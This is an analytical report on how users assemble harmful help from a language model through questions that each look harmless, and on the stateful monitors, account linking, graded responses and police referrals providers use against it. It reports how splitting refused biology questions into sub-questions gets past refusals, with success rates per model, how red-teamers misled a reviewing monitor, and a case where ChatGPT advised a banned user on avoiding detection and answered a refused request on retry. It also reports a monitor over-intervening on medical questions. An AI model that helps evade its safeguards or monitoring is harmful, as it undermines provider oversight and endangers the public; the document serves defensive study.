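| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |

Honest users lose just as much. If blanks are worth nothing to them, the average usefulness of an answer falls by exactly the factor $t$, so a provider that plans for 20 answers loses 90 percent of the model's usefulness wherever it applies the mechanism. The provider could limit the loss by applying the mechanism only to dangerous subjects, but the chemists would still get blanks.

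A better mechanism can't remove the trade-off entirely. Under any mechanism that limits each answer to $\epsilon$, an honest user can learn at most $\epsilon$ plus two other terms from an answer. The first is how much uncertainty about the honest question would remain for someone who already knew the attacker's beliefs about the forbidden question. The second is how much the attacker learns from the answer about harmless conclusions. A developer asking about page layout may therefore lose little, but one who needs the same detail as the fraudster can learn little more than the fraudster is allowed to.

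A mechanism that remembered the user could do better by giving full answers until the total reached 1, so an honest user who asked two mildly revealing questions would notice no restriction. This works only while the provider recognises the user, because the total starts again from zero with a new account.

A developer who has shown that each answer leaks nothing by itself hasn't shown that the answers leak nothing together, because the term $D$ can still be above zero. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. One answer gives a random digit, 4, and another gives 3, the digit that must be added to 4 to get the secret, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Either digit alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely, so each answer leaks nothing and $k\epsilon$ is zero. Together they leak $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and all of it comes from $D$. Real answers seldom divide a secret this neatly. Glukhov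 and colleagues note that $D$ vanishes if the answers are deterministic or independent once the truth is fixed, which could hold if they all follow from a single fact the model knows.

Unlike the filtering theorem, this argument needs no cryptography. But no provider can calculate the limits for a real service, because it would have to know what every possible attacker already believes. Multiple-choice questions make an attacking model's beliefs measurable, because the model assigns a probability to each option. Glukhov and colleagues took questions from WMDP, a public collection used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and kept those that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. They then used Llama Guard 3 to check every input and output.

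With a small Mistral model as the attacker, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 when the question was split, compared with 0.43 for a method that looks for a way to get the whole question answered. Out of about six exchanges per attack, the guard flagged an average of 0.34 when the question was split and 1.15 with the other method. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage with this attacker could have been due to chance.

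### Refusing the whole and answering the parts

WMDP is a poor test of refusals, because well-guarded models answer almost all of it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of its questions. They built a harder set, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), for an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with them. The attacker's gain from the strong model is the uplift:

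$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model can already do the tasks, there is little uplift to measure.

GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. The researchers kept a question if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 passed the second. The final set has 50 biology questions, about 1 percent of the candidates, or 0.7 percent if there were 7,500 candidates, according to an appendix. There are also 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the uplift was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

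The table gives the percentage of biology questions the attacker answered correctly. The second column shows the score from the best of four jailbreak methods for each model. Every attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Question split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
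| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of the questions when asked directly, but 48.3 percent of the sub-questions they were split into. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3 percent and 42 percent. With 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but GPT-5's gain is too large to dismiss for that reason. Splitting helped most on the questions the models refused most often when asked directly, and it lowered accuracy on questions they would answer anyway. The gain therefore seems to come from avoiding refusals, not from making the questions easier. GPT-5 still left more than half the sub-questions unanswered, so its safeguards had some effect on them.

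Guessing among four options would give 25 percent. The weak model scored between 28 and 33 percent when it answered the sub-questions itself, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 points.

BSD is good evidence that a model can refuse a question and still help answer it, but weak evidence about how much real harm would follow. Picking the right option on a multiple-choice question doesn't show that someone could make anything in a laboratory, where practical skill and materials also matter. The attacking model could also use the list of options, which always included the correct one, when it wrote the sub-questions, and a real attacker has no such list. Finally, the answers count as correct because several models agreed on them, and models can share a mistake.

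### Keeping the most suspicious messages

The sub-questions were hard to detect one at a time. Llama Guard 3 distinguished sub-questions of refused BSD questions from those of answered WMDP questions with an AUROC of 0.60, little better than guessing. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUROC to 0.76. For jailbreak prompts, the AUROC was 0.71 before such training and 0.89 after.

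Brown and colleagues then tried judging the user. Their main detector uses the trained Llama Guard to score each message for suspicion. It keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring messages, however old they are, because a detector that keeps only the latest messages fails if enough ordinary ones push the harmful ones out. A classifier then reads the stored messages, most suspicious first, and labels the user harmful or benign. A user labeled harmful gets no more answers.

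With the trained Llama Guard as the classifier, memory raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because a larger model is better at finding a pattern in 30 messages.

The results are much weaker at high recall. When the threshold was set to catch 90 percent of harmful users, between 81 and 87 percent of alarms were false. (The paper labels this column "FPR", but every value equals one minus the precision, which is the share of alarms that are false.) The share hardly changed whether one in 10 or one in 4,000 of a harmful user's messages was harmful. The paper presents this stability as a strength, but the user histories it describes have at most 400 messages. If the same lengths apply here, fewer than one in ten harmful users would have sent even one harmful message at the lowest rate, and a detector could catch 90 percent of them only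 by flagging nearly everybody. The steady figures may mostly reflect the share of harmful users in the test.

The test also doesn't measure how soon the detector raises an alarm. The stated aim is to flag a user before the harmful task is complete, but in each test the detector classifies the user's history only once, at a chosen length.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that a monitor that read every incoming message from all sessions in one long text worked worse than one that read a ranked memory of 50 fragments. The monitors were tested first on attacks diluted with ordinary messages, then on attacks rewritten so that only the combination of sessions revealed them. On the second set, the monitor with the full log lost about half its recall, as did one that judged each session separately. The full log fitted easily within the model's input limit, so the monitor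 missed attacks even though the evidence was in its input. Only the monitor with the ranked memory kept its recall on both sets.

Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, an agent-security company. Each set has only 54 scenarios, and all the monitors ran on Claude models with first-draft instructions, so the result is little more than a reason to test a small memory against a full log.

In a full log, harmless lines from separate sessions can also combine into an instruction to the monitor. A ranked memory that changes order after every message requires more computation, because a model can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of its input stays the same.

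### Keeping what the answers supplied

A memory of suspicious messages works only if the harmful pieces look more suspicious than most of what the user sends. The three phishing questions might not look that suspicious, and an honest question about how to recognise phishing could score higher and replace them in the memory.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, therefore keeps a list of what the user has obtained. Experts first break each kind of attack into components, such as a login form that captures passwords and code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components it contains. Magnet adds these to the user's list and never removes them. It flags the user when the list includes a chosen share of the components for any one attack. A reviewer can then check a specific claim, such as that the user has four of the five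 components of a phishing kit.

They compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session alone and one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages. The published percentages fit a test set of 168 harmful and 168 benign scenarios, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Harmful caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 |

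Both kinds of memory helped a lot, but the five extra attacks that Magnet caught could easily be due to chance. The better evidence for Magnet comes from a test in which the attacker repeated messages from one session to crowd out the rest. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59 to 43 percent for the 20-message memory and from 73 to 66 percent for Magnet. But recall for the 20-message memory had risen to 71 percent at 15 copies, so these figures are noisy.

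Isak and Dressman argue that benign sessions add nothing to the inventory. This holds only if benign work never produces a listed component, but web developers often build login forms. Suppose an attack has three components, and each session of an honest developer has a 1 percent chance of producing each one. After 100 sessions, the developer has about a 63 percent chance of having produced any given component, and about a 25 percent chance of having produced all three if they are independent. If marks in the inventory never expire, it will eventually flag many honest long-term users. The provider could let old marks expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for that to happen before building the next component.

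Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet also can't detect an attack unless an expert has broken it down in advance. Their test covered only phishing and incendiary devices.

Azarafrooz disagrees with Isak and Dressman about which side of the conversation to track. Azarafrooz argues for the user's messages, because the attacker's goal shapes them first and every later stage can only lose information about that goal. Isak and Dressman reply that a user can easily disguise a purpose, but not the content of the output. Azarafrooz's argument is sound for identifying the goal, but a provider also needs to know what the user has obtained, which it can determine only from the model's answers.

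### Linking accounts by what they ask

These detectors all need to know which sessions belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests from all accounts. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the current session and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the session into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content.
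3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of sessions. It adds the session to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close.
4. If the session is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. If a million sessions form 1,000 clusters, the third step takes 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. Few requests reach the fourth step, so about 99 percent of traffic is hardly slower than before.

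The researchers tested the monitor on cybersecurity exercises split among agents in separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20 percent of those split across accounts. They then hid the attacks in recorded traffic from coding and web-browsing agents.

| Benign sessions per attack session | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Benign sessions refused (%) |
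|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0 | 4.30 |

At the same recall, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many benign sessions, but at 4.3 percent it would still refuse 43,000 out of a million. Misuse in a real service would also be much rarer than one session in 100, and the researchers report that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. The benign traffic was mostly ordinary software and web work, so the test doesn't show how many professional security researchers the monitor would refuse.

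This study did measure time to detection. With 100 benign sessions per attack session, the stateful monitor cut the number of harmful steps before an alarm from 37.2 to 25.4, on a measure of the slowest detections. An attacker can still do a lot in 25 steps. At the setting compared, the stateful monitor caught 85.0 percent of attacks and the ordinary one caught 68.3 percent. The measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so some of the apparent gain in speed comes from missing fewer attacks.

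Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts using 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous sessions could stay in memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to look at several related clusters and remove duplicates. The monitor caught 82 percent of the sessions in which the attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false evidence.

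The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same prompt when they change accounts. It raised alarms more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text within the same conversation helped only at first. A monitor that checks each session separately therefore misses evidence that attackers leave in other sessions as they experiment.

But similar requests don't prove that one person sent them. Thousands of honest developers ask questions like the three phishing questions, and if none of the three looks even slightly suspicious, there is no suspicion to add up across the cluster. The method suits attacks whose parts share something distinctive. A system that uses it can also refuse one person's request partly because of what strangers asked.

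### What providers say they do

Anthropic has described two ways to look across many conversations. One is Clio, which groups conversations by content. Brown and colleagues (2025) describe it as clustering millions of snippets to find coordinated abuse, but criticise it for lacking quantitative results and not considering defences that follow individual users. Brown and colleagues (2026) argue that regrouping all earlier conversations whenever a request arrives would be too slow for live use. Such a system is better suited to finding a campaign afterwards than to blocking the next answer.

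The other method is hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can start from an overview of a large volume of traffic. This can miss aggregate harm because each summary leaves out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. For example, "the user asked about email delivery" might be an accurate summary but omit the last piece of a phishing kit. Isak and Dressman make the same objection to any defence that compresses a user's history.

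Companies also act on accounts. The 2025 paper cites an OpenAI report on people who used language models at every stage of fraudulent job applications. Cover letters and interview answers look the same whether or not the applicant is real, so OpenAI had to compare the activity of many users. The 2026 paper says that Anthropic combined evidence from separate agent sessions in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified. No recall, the share of actual misuse that was detected, is given for either case. As the 2025 paper points out, Anthropic didn't specify how the group had divided its work across identities, so the case can't show how well account-level detection works against a user with many accounts.

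### Several accounts and several providers

The simplest way for a user to evade tracking is to open more accounts. In Glukhov and colleagues' terms, a user with five accounts can get up to five times the permitted leakage, even if every account stays within its limit.

Brown and colleagues reply that each new account may need a new payment method or identity check, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to get, for example through stronger payment verification. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts by payment details, device, login tokens or internet address. These links can be wrong, since a whole university may share one internet address. A cautious provider might review two accounts together because they share an address, but require stronger evidence before acting on either.

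A user who splits questions between providers is harder to follow, because each company can link only the sessions and accounts on its own service. Companies could share evidence about suspected users, but this would also spread suspicion of innocent people. An intermediary that offers models from several developers can sometimes follow the user more easily. In the *Magnet* experiment, GitHub Copilot gave access to all nine models, which came from three developers. A service like that could keep one inventory for a user who moves between models, while each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models.

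### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's monitoring. If such a model can do the whole task, monitoring users of a closed model achieves little. To test this, Brown and colleagues replaced their weak attacker with much stronger open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of BSD biology questions each model answered correctly, alone and with GPT-5 answering sub-questions.

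| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 |

GPT-5 did not raise Qwen3's score. It raised Llama's by 37 points, but mostly because Llama refused many questions when asked directly. Others have shown that modest retraining can remove such refusals. Strong models, including a Qwen3 model, also helped select the questions by agreeing on the answers, which probably inflates Qwen3's score.

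The researchers give several reasons why monitoring could still matter. A provider may run a model a hundred times faster than an attacker could, or connect it to tools and data the attacker lacks. Two models can also have different strengths, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern long and difficult tasks, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure. A provider should therefore check whether its model adds anything to what people can already download, and check again whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

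### Data the provider does not keep

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider deletes their prompts and answers soon after processing. This rules out defences that reread old conversations for these customers, but a session monitor can still work because the conversation is available while it is going on.

One response is for the provider to update Magnet's inventory during the session and then delete the conversation. The inventory needs only one yes-or-no mark per component, so a list of 200 components takes 200 bits. But a mark showing that a user obtained a password-capturing form is still information about that user, and a customer may reasonably regard it as retained data. Deleting the conversation also leaves a reviewer with nothing to check if the user disputes the mark.

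The alternative is for the customer to do the monitoring. This may be necessary anyway when a company builds its own product on a model, because the provider may see thousands of the company's users as a single account. Their requests would all go into one inventory, and the provider would either raise constant false alarms or have to ignore the account. The company can tell its users apart, so it could give the provider a stable code for each person instead of a name, or run the stateful defence itself.

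### Privacy

A session monitor can discard an innocent conversation when it ends, but a stateful defence has to keep some evidence about people who have done nothing wrong, because it can't yet tell which of them will return for the last piece of a harmful task. BSD's memory keeps this evidence in its most sensitive form, storing the 30 messages from each user that look worst out of context. A novelist's or nurse's stored messages could be very misleading, and leaking them could itself cause harm.

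The designs differ in how much they expose about users. Clio reports on groups of conversations, which protects individuals' privacy better but gives a provider less to act on when one person is assembling something dangerous. Magnet's marks reveal less than messages do. The monitor that links accounts stores suspicious excerpts from many users and shows them together to a language model, though only for a small share of requests.

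A provider can reduce the intrusion by limiting the defence to a few severe kinds of harm and by deleting evidence after a fixed time. Both choices make the defence miss some harm, and the provider can measure how much. For example, if it deletes evidence after 30 days, it can test the detector on recorded attacks spread over 10, 30 and 90 days to see how much recall it loses.

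## Responding to an alarm

Evidence about a user is only worth collecting if the provider has a suitable response to it. The provider can do much more than answer or refuse, and some mistaken responses are far easier to undo than others.

### Eight responses

The table runs from the mildest response to the most severe. The last column suggests what a provider should require first.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence to require |
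|---|---|---|
| A more general answer | An honest user loses some detail | A risky subject and a request for working detail |
| A question about purpose | A delay, and perhaps an intrusive question | Real ambiguity that an answer could resolve |
| Redirection to a safer goal | The user gets help with something else | A likely legitimate need that the safer goal would meet |
| Withholding one answer | The user has to look elsewhere | A good chance that this answer completes something harmful |
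| Ending the session | Lost work, or an agent's task left half done | Continued pursuit of the goal after a refusal |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | A score high enough that reviewers can keep up |
| Suspending the account | Lost access to all work and records | A violation that a person has confirmed, with a right of appeal |
| Referral to authorities | A police visit, and perhaps a lasting record | Signs of danger to someone, assessed by trained people |

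Software has to choose among the first four responses within seconds. Human review usually comes too late to stop the answer that raised the alarm, so it is mainly used to gather evidence for the two responses below it, including any pattern of refused requests. An automatic alarm alone should not trigger a suspension or a referral, because most alarms are false when misuse is rare.

OpenAI's published process largely follows this order. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, which trained staff then review in context. If the staff confirm a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and hears appeals. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Closing accounts is routine, and Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026)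 reports bans on romance scammers and on accounts linked to influence operations.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced two more steps. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A temporary pause is a useful addition because the company can easily reverse it.

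Evidence that justifies one response to an alarm may be too weak to justify another. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries that ChatGPT uses as context for more careful answers. The company reports that safe responses improved by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others, and that the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An occasional error matters little if it only makes an answer more cautious, but a reviewer should read the original messages before suspending an account.

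### What a mild response changes

A monitor that can only pass or block has to wait until the evidence of misuse is fairly strong, because blocking harms honest users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the third phishing answer does 100 units of harm if a fraudster gets it, and that refusing it does 10 units of harm to an honest developer. A general answer would do 2 units of harm if the user is the developer and 20 if the user is the fraudster. The table shows the expected harm from each response.

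| Chance that the user is a fraudster | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | **1.0** | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | **2.9** | 9.5 |
| 15% | 15.0 | **4.7** | 8.5 |
| 40% | 40.0 | 9.2 | **6.0** |

If the monitor can choose only between a full answer and a refusal, it should refuse once the chance of fraud passes about 9 percent. If it can also give a general answer, it should switch to that at about 2.4 percent and refuse only above 29 percent, so it acts earlier and turns away fewer honest people.

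This depends on the general answer being much less useful to the fraudster. If he needs only a hint to finish the site, the middle column loses its advantage. Safe completions, which train the model itself to withhold detail, have the same weakness.

### TrajSafe

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) trained a monitor called TrajSafe to choose among such responses. Before each answer, TrajSafe reads the conversation and the new question, then either stays silent or writes an instruction to the assistant that the user does not see. Its twelve possible actions, including silence, fall into five families.

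| Family | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Engage | Answers normally, or adds a caveat or safety fact |
| Probe | Asks what the request means, whether the user has permission, or where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | Answers more generally, leaves out the riskiest part, or explains the risk instead of the method |
| Divert | Suggests a safer goal, sends the request to a specialist or a stricter system, or refuses while offering related help |
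| Hard refuse | Declines, with a brief reason and no alternative |

In response to the third phishing question, the model might probe by asking who owns the site the page imitates, or divert the conversation by offering to help protect customers from fake pages.

TrajSafe is a small model with 3 billion parameters, trained in two stages. In the first, it learned the format from simulated conversations based on 50 malicious and 50 benign scenarios. Some actions rarely came up in these conversations, so the researchers replaced every intervention with one picked at random from the eleven available.

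The second stage was reinforcement learning on 250 scenarios of each kind. A second model played the user. At each turn, TrajSafe wrote two alternative instructions, and the program continued the conversation from both, for up to five turns and 16 branches. The researchers could then compare what different interventions led to from the same starting point. Each finished conversation earned the reward

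$$R=0.5\,(1-h)+0.5\,s$$

where $h$ is a classifier's estimate of how harmful the conversation was, from 0 to 1, and $s$ scores how sparingly TrajSafe intervened. In a benign conversation, $s$ is 1 if it never intervened. Otherwise $s$ is 0.3 times the share of turns it left alone. In a malicious one, $s$ is 0 for no interventions and 1 for one or two, and each further intervention takes off 0.3. For five-turn conversations with invented values of $h$, the rewards are:

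| Conversation | Interventions | $h$ | $s$ | $R$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Benign | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Malicious | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Malicious | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The reward treats all interventions alike, so it penalizes an unnecessary caveat as much as an unnecessary hard refusal. Even so, the trained monitor mostly diverted or probed in malicious conversations. This tendency may partly come from the first stage, where a hard refusal was only one of eleven equally likely interventions. A developer who wanted milder interventions could make the penalty for an unnecessary intervention grow with its severity.

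### The HarmAmp test

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on their own benchmark, HarmAmp, which has 432 malicious and 446 benign scenarios. The malicious scenarios come from existing collections of harmful requests. Each request had to require more help than a web search provides, aim at something usable such as working code, and take at least three stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened the requests, rewrote many that failed, and turned each into a plan of about four steps. The researchers checked the results. In nearly two thirds of the malicious plans, the user lacks technical knowledge and gets it from the model. The others involve profiling a target or repeating an attack on a larger scale.

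The test used 132 malicious scenarios and 146 benign ones that sound risky. A simulated user followed a plan for each scenario and adapted its questions to the model's answers. Without a monitor, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer in 9.8 percent of the malicious scenarios when the user asked for everything at once, and in 86.4 percent when the user spread the request over several turns. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 0 to 14.4 percent.

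The table gives the percentage of malicious conversations with a harmful answer and the percentage of benign ones with an unnecessary refusal.

| Monitor | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Refused | GPT-5-mini: harmful | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 | 12.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts and answers | 53.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| GPT-oss-safeguard, prompts only | 29.5 | 55.5 | 6.1 | 53.4 |
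| GPT-oss-safeguard, prompts and answers | 37.1 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| Untrained model with instructions | 54.5 | 34.2 | 9.8 | 26.7 |
| TrajSafe, first stage only | 40.9 | 15.1 | 5.3 | 18.5 |
| TrajSafe | 9.8 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 15.1 |

TrajSafe did best on both measures. With GPT-5-mini, harmful conversations fell from 19 to 1, while unnecessary refusals rose from 18 to 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning without the branching conversations left Llama's rate of harmful conversations at 20.5 percent, about twice the rate with them. On scenarios from AgentHarm, a separate collection, TrajSafe cut Llama's rate from 73.1 to 15.4 percent. It lengthened each turn by about a third, from 9.6 to 12.9 seconds.

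TrajSafe also intervened on about 13 percent of the questions in a general-knowledge exam. Overall scores hardly changed, but the losses were concentrated in law and medicine. TrajSafe sometimes treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and had the assistant recommend a specialist. A doctor using the assistant at work could run into the same problem.

### Steering compared with blocking

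None of the guards in the table blocked anything. When a guard flagged a text, the researchers added to the assistant's instructions a warning that the assistant could ignore. GPT-oss-safeguard, reading only prompts, flagged 76 percent of the turns in malicious conversations with Llama, but Llama still gave a harmful answer in 29.5 percent of those conversations. Blocking the flagged turns would presumably have prevented many of these answers. The table therefore compares specific instructions with general warnings, and doesn't show whether steering works better than blocking.

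Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate, their pass-or-block monitor, on different conversations from TrajSafe's, so the two monitors' scores can't be compared directly. But TurnGate has the advantage of reading the proposed answer, which TrajSafe has to predict. Another advantage is that software enforces TurnGate's decision, whereas TrajSafe depends on the assistant to follow instructions. A developer could use both, with TrajSafe steering the answer and TurnGate checking it before the user sees it.

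The HarmAmp results are also weaker evidence about aggregate harm than the multi-turn design suggests. The WildGuard classifier judged whether the assistant had given a harmful answer, so a series of answers that each look harmless could count as safe. In the paper's detailed example, a parent alternates between asking how to secretly monitor a teenager's phone and asking about open forms of parental control. TrajSafe intervenes on the two secretive requests and allows the other three. These decisions seem sensible, but TrajSafe could have made all five from the current message alone.

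Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can't match the variety of real attackers, and that real attackers might learn to evade TrajSafe. Their test covers only single-session text conversations.

### Why an answer about purpose is weak evidence

Suppose a monitor puts the chance of fraud at 10 percent and has the assistant ask what the page is for. If 95 percent of honest developers and 85 percent of fraudsters describe an ordinary business site, that description lowers the chance only to 9 percent. The remaining 5 percent of honest developers and 15 percent of fraudsters would give a suspicious reply, which would raise the chance to 25 percent. But fraudsters would soon learn which replies work, and the question would then catch mostly honest people who express themselves badly.

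A plausible reply should therefore never be enough to release the last piece. In the logs that Talos studied, a model dropped its objections in response to an unsupported claim about who owned a mailing list. By contrast, OpenAI's new limits on detail about past mass attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", according to Constantin. Users can't get around these limits by lying about their reasons, but the limits also apply to historians who explain theirs honestly.

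Asking the user to clarify can still help, because some requests are just unclear and a reply puts a claim on record that later messages may contradict. Asking is most useful when the provider can check the reply. For instance, someone who claims to own a website can prove they control it by adding a code the provider supplies.

### Obstructed researchers and verified access

Health researchers need much of the knowledge that biological safeguards restrict. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with work on a pathogen by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't include what they asked or how much time they lost, but even a short delay could matter in an outbreak.

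Digital Trends reports that after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved. But its executives have been reluctant to make the models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug developers rely on the answers.

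Verified access resolves this conflict for some users. The provider checks a person's identity, employer and field of work in advance, then applies looser limits to that account. This gives the provider information that the conversation doesn't contain. In the earlier example, a general answer was the best choice when the chance of misuse was 15 percent. If only 0.5 percent of verified users who ask the same question mean harm, a full answer has an expected loss of 0.5 and becomes the best choice.

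The result changes if the possible harm is much greater. If it is 100,000 units instead of 100, a full answer to a verified user has an expected loss of 500, compared with about 10 for a refusal. Verification therefore justifies giving more detail on most subjects, but not answering every question about the most dangerous ones.

Verification also establishes who someone is, but not what they intend. An employee can misuse a genuine account, or someone else can steal it. The provider should keep monitoring verified accounts and limit each to the field it was approved for. A virologist, for example, rarely needs help breaking into networks. In cybersecurity, the provider could also limit approval to specific systems whose owners have authorised a test. The operators behind GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for security firms, a claim that a provider could have tested by requiring proof.

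Large institutions would qualify most easily. Students, independent security researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries may lack the paperwork, although their work can be just as legitimate. A process that takes weeks would be too slow in an outbreak, so public-health agencies would have to enrol their staff beforehand.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

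O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers banned it for breaking the usage policy. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required at the time for a referral to the police. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence scenarios over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated the case, some of whom urged the company's leaders to alert the police. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

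She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the police had named her. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based on a review of chat records, reports that she moved to the account soon after the ban and that the chatbot advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. She continued to discuss firearms with it until the month of the attack. In one exchange, ChatGPT declined a request, then answered when she tried again.

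A ban works better against a scammer, who loses money each time he has to replace an account, than against someone planning a single attack. In this case the ban may even have left OpenAI with less information, because the company no longer connected what she wrote with the warning it already had. Withholding one answer is similarly weak if the system keeps no record of the refusal when the user retries.

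Other companies also had parts of the record. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that Roblox banned an account of hers over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and that posts on other sites described psychotic episodes and an interest in mass shooters.

OpenAI had begun loosening its referral criteria before the shooting, according to O'Leary. A case can now qualify for referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and mental health specialists help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town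 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

### Whether to tell the police

Refusals and bans affect what a person gets from one product, but if a company refers the person to the police, officers can visit them and perhaps remove weapons. The company may also be the only one that knows of the danger. British Columbia, along with survivors and witnesses, is suing OpenAI for negligence. The province's former attorney general, Niki Sharma, argues that technology companies have regulated themselves for too long, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

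In explaining its original decision to CityNews, OpenAI argued against frequent referrals because police who arrive unannounced can cause distress and reporting private conversations raises privacy concerns. Most people who write about violence will never attack anyone. Suppose ten of 10,000 flagged users are dangerous, and reviewers refer nine of them and 1 percent of the others. Police would then visit about 100 harmless people to reach nine dangerous ones. Some of those 100 might be novelists, and others might be ill and frightened by their own thoughts. People who come to expect a police visit may also stop telling anyone about such thoughts.

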